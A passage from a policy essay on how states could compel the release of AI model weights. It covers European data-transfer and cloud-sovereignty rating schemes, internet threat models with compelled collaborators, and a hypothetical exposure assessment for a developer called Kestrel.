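Lawsuits and diplomacy take months, however, and someone can take a copy of the weights in an afternoon. Whether an order is lawful also depends on which state's law applies. If Belmar's police order an engineer to copy Kestrel's weights, Belmar's courts may uphold the order while Kestrel's home state treats the copying as theft. A framework that excluded lawful orders would have to choose whose law counts. If it accepted each state's own law, it would exclude almost everything a state does openly through its police.

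The dispute is partly about blame, because calling something an attack accuses somebody. But a framework can cover compulsion without accusing anyone, just as engineers protect data centres against floods. It could list "compelled release" under its own heading and record whether a copy of the weights could leave and who would know. It could also ask for less protection against a public order from a home-state court, which the developer can contest, than against a secret order or one from a host state. The company's board and lawyers would still decide whether to comply, appeal or refuse.

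### Transfer assessments after Schrems II

European data-protection law already requires companies to assess the risk of another state's lawful demands. In July 2020 the European Union's highest court ruled on a complaint by the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems about Facebook sending users' data to the United States. The court struck down the Privacy Shield, an agreement that had allowed such transfers, because American surveillance law, including Section 702, went further than necessary and gave Europeans no effective remedy. Companies could still send data abroad under standard contract clauses, but they had to check whether the destination's law would let the recipient honor the contract.

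In 2021 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, explained how a company should check that data it sends abroad stays protected. The company lists its transfers, examines the law and practice of each destination, adds protection where the law falls short, and repeats the process periodically. Encryption is adequate if only the sender, or someone it trusts in Europe, holds the key. But the board could find no technical measure that works when a foreign cloud company needs to process the data unencrypted and its government has excessive powers to access it. The same difficulty arises with model weights when a foreign cloud company runs the model.

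These assessments measure legal exposure for one transfer to one country, which is close to the pair that a single scale misses. Critics mostly object to who has to do the work. Thousands of companies, many without a specialist lawyer, had to judge foreign surveillance laws that the court had taken years to examine.

They also disagreed about whether the likelihood of a request for data matters. The board's 2020 draft told companies not to rely on how likely the authorities were to ask for the data. After businesses objected, the final version let companies consider whether the authorities used a troublesome law in practice. Austria's regulator nevertheless rejected a similar argument about Google's web-analytics service in 2022. The following year the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for transfers that Meta had assessed and defended as lawful, so regulators may not accept a company's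 own assessment.

### Europe's levels of cloud sovereignty

European institutions now also rate the companies that store their data. The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) sets eight objectives for cloud services, including one on law and jurisdiction. For that objective, evaluators assess a service's exposure to foreign laws with cross-border reach, such as the US CLOUD Act and China's Cybersecurity Law, and any channel through which a foreign authority could compel access.

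The framework gives each of its eight objectives a level from SEAL-0, where foreigners have exclusive control, to SEAL-4, where the service depends on no foreign law or critical supplier. It also adds up the points for all the objectives into a separate percentage score, in which supply chains count for 20 percent and legal exposure for only 10. A service could therefore score zero on legal exposure and still reach 90 percent overall. The Commission gave legal exposure a low weight because the rest of the tender already contained legal safeguards.

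CISPE's *No Such Thing as “75% Sovereign”* (2025) calls the European Commission's score "an average of weighted averages" that can hide inconvenient truths. CISPE represents European cloud companies, which would gain from a stricter test, but its arithmetic is sound. Fermigier (2025), in *Comparing the European Commission's Cloud Sovereignty Framework with the EuroStack Proposal*, describes an industry group's rival design, which requires a provider to meet the condition of jurisdictional control before it is scored on anything else.

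The levels partly address this criticism. The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance*, published in June 2026, sets a service's overall level at the lowest it achieves on any objective. The score is used only to rank bidders that have reached the required level, so a bidder can't make up for a foreign owner by using renewable energy.

The Commission first used the method in a tender worth up to €180 million over six years, which required SEAL-2. The European Commission's *Commission advances cloud sovereignty through strategic procurement* (2026) names four winners. Three develop their own technology and reached SEAL-3. The fourth, a group using Google Cloud technology run by European companies, reached SEAL-2. These results count against CISPE's prediction that most European companies would score below the large foreign providers, although the announcement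 covers only the winners.

In its own review, the Commission concluded that SEAL-4 was not relevant for now because Europe depends on foreign chips and hardware. It also found that checking bidders' self-declarations took a great deal of work.

A law proposed in June 2026, the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), would turn a similar idea into four levels for cloud services sold to public bodies. According to Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026), they would work as follows:

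| Level | Main conditions on foreign control |
|---|---|
| 1 | Data stays in the EU. A foreign-controlled provider guarantees that it need not report unexploited software flaws to a foreign government |
| 2 | All staff and equipment are in the EU. A foreign-controlled provider takes measures against foreign access and trade controls |
| 3 | The owner is European, or comes from a country that the Commission has approved |
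| 4 | The owner is European without exception, and no foreign entity controls the software's development |

The level 1 condition would exclude a provider subject to China's 2021 rule on reporting software vulnerabilities. According to Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans*, the CLOUD Act would prevent an American company from reaching level 3 on its own. In *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026), Jones Day expects the core of the proposal to survive negotiations, which are due to end in late 2027.

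Some critics find these frameworks too strict, and others find them too lax. ICLE's *Europe's Sovereignty Stack* argues that the top levels confuse sovereignty with insulation from foreign law, ownership and suppliers, which Europe cannot realistically obtain for advanced chips or frontier models. heise online's *Criticism of BSI framework* reports CISPE's complaint that a German list of criteria for cloud autonomy examined the main provider but still let American companies work as subcontractors, which would leave the data exposed to American law. The Commission's guidance avoids this by covering the whole chain of subcontractors and suppliers.

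These European methods have a larger gap for AI weights. They rely on European law to protect against foreign law, so a French developer could store its weights on a SEAL-4 service and still have no protection against a French order. They also measure little of the pressure on individuals. At the proposed level 3, the people involved in the service must generally be EU citizens, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*. Like hiring by nationality, that rule doesn't account for pressure through relatives abroad.

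### Internet threat models with compelled helpers

Internet engineers had to account for cooperation with governments after Edward Snowden's leaks. *Confidentiality in the Face of Pervasive Surveillance* (Barnes, Schneier and colleagues, 2015) defines a "collaborator" as a legitimate participant in a communication who deliberately or unwittingly gives an attacker information about it. The collaborator may pass on an encryption key or the content itself.

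An early draft by Barnes classifies attacks by how often the attacker needs a collaborator's help. In "static" key exfiltration, the attacker gets a key once or rarely, as when Lavabit surrendered its keys, while in "dynamic" exfiltration the attacker gets a new key for every session. Another draft, by Hardie (2016), matches these attacks with defences. It recommends separate keys for each session to protect against a key that was handed over once, and transparency and checks on the machines at each end to protect against a collaborator who keeps supplying keys. The distinction is useful for weights because someone who copies the whole file needs to cooperate only once.

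This threat model is of limited use for coercion. It assumes an attacker who wants to eavesdrop on everyone without being noticed, so it does not focus on legal orders about one company. It also puts an eager informer and a manager facing prison in the same category because both cooperate deliberately. They need different responses, since a company can offer the manager a lawyer and somewhere safe to live.

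Christopher Soghoian and Sid Stamm took jurisdiction into account more directly in the paper *Certified Lies*, first circulated in 2010. Browsers trust hundreds of organisations to issue certificates, which prove that a website is genuine. Soghoian and Stamm warned that a government could compel one of these organisations to issue a false certificate and use it to intercept traffic. They proposed a browser add-on that would remember the country of each site's certificate issuer and warn the user if the country changed.

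Soghoian and Stamm reasoned that a government able to compel a site's usual issuer could often compel the site itself, so the warning should focus on issuers in other countries. The add-on could not detect an order to an issuer in the same country, and a site that changed issuers for ordinary reasons could trigger a false alarm. The researchers had no direct evidence that any government had used the method, but they showed that companies were selling equipment suited to it. They included the threat because governments had the power to carry it out, and AI developers are in the same position.

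### An exposure assessment for Kestrel

Suppose that Kestrel, whose home state is Corland, has since taken copying rights away from its Belmar office. Five people in Corland can approve a copy of the weights, and three must agree. Kestrel also rents a data centre in Belmar that runs the model for customers, using decryption keys sent from Corland. Two of the approvers have parents in a country called Dunmere, whose state fund owns 8 percent of Kestrel. An assessor could give each state a rating on this scale:

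- 0 means that it has no hold on anyone or anything connected with the weights.
- 1 means that the people and sites it can reach couldn't release a copy, even together.
- 2 means that it can seize machines containing the weights, and only technical protection would stop it from copying them.
- 3 means that the people it can reach are enough to release a copy.

| State | Hacking | What it can reach | Exposure | Would anyone out of its reach know in time? |
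|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corland | OC4 | Headquarters and all five approvers | 3 | Not if the order is secret |
| Belmar | OC2 | Rented data centre and sales staff | 2 | Probably, if the machines raise an alarm |
| Dunmere | OC4 | Parents of two approvers, and an investor | 1 | Yes, the other approvers |
| Arden | OC5 | Nothing | 0 | Depends on Kestrel's monitoring |

Arden ranks first and Belmar last in the hacking column, while Corland ranks first and Arden last in the exposure column. Kestrel needs both columns because strong protection against hackers is still its main defence against Arden. The average exposure of 1.5 doesn't help Kestrel decide what to do. Applied here, the Commission's rule of taking the lowest level would mean taking the worst rating, which is 3.

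Under that rule, nearly every company would get a 3, because most developers' home states could reach enough people to release a copy. The rating would then distinguish between companies no better than SEAL-4 does between cloud services. It makes more sense to report the home state separately and apply the worst-rating rule to all the other states. Kestrel would then get a 3 for its home state and a 2 elsewhere.

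If Kestrel appoints a third approver with parents in Dunmere, that state's rating rises from 1 to 3. Kestrel could still appoint the candidate and bring the rating back to 1 by requiring four approvals out of five. Copies would then take longer to approve, and two absences would block them.

The ratings could be too low if, for example, one of the other three approvers takes a holiday in Dunmere, which would give that state a hold on three people for a week, or if Dunmere and Belmar cooperate. The ratings do not measure how likely a state is to act, so a low rating does not mean that a state is friendly. Kestrel should judge that likelihood itself when it decides which rating to reduce first.

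### Who could carry out the assessment

The completed table would help anyone planning to steal the weights, especially if it named the two approvers with parents in Dunmere. RAND accepts that developers hold information about their own threats that they cannot responsibly share. But a developer that assesses itself has a reason to rate itself generously, and the Commission found that bidders' declarations took a lot of work to check.

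Government inspectors would have the authority to examine everything, but the home state is one of the states under assessment, and its inspectors would leave with an accurate list of the people it would need to pressure to obtain the weights. A private auditor is more independent, but it may also have to obey a secret order to hand over its files. If the auditor were based in another country, that order could come from that country's government instead.

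The European Commission's draft proposal offers a partial model. Independent auditors would examine services at levels 2 to 4, and only the auditor and the national authority would see the audit report. The public would see a register of recognised services, including any recognition withdrawn in the previous five years. Providers would have to report important changes, which for Kestrel would include a new office or a new investor.

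Consistent ratings would be harder to achieve. Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services* reports that each member state would use common criteria to decide which services need which level, and the results are likely to diverge, according to Inside Global Tech. If auditors differed in the same way, two AI developers' exposure ratings would be hard to compare.

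An AI developer could split the assessment so that no outsider sees all the information. One assessor could study sites, suppliers and owners, about which much is already public. Another, in a different country, could ask the developer's personnel office whether any state other than the home state has leverage over enough approvers to release a copy. The office would confidentially ask only the five approvers, and the assessor would record only yes or no. To catch false answers, the assessor could interview approvers privately without keeping notes that name them.

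The developer could then publish one sentence, such as "no state other than our home state has an exposure rating above 2". Customers and regulators could use it to compare companies, and an attacker would not learn which state or whose parents lay behind the rating. Changes to the sentence can still leak information. If Kestrel's published rating rose a month after it opened an office, most readers could guess the reason. Publishing once a year, on a fixed date, would make the guess harder, though the assessors and the company's board would still need to know about changes at once.
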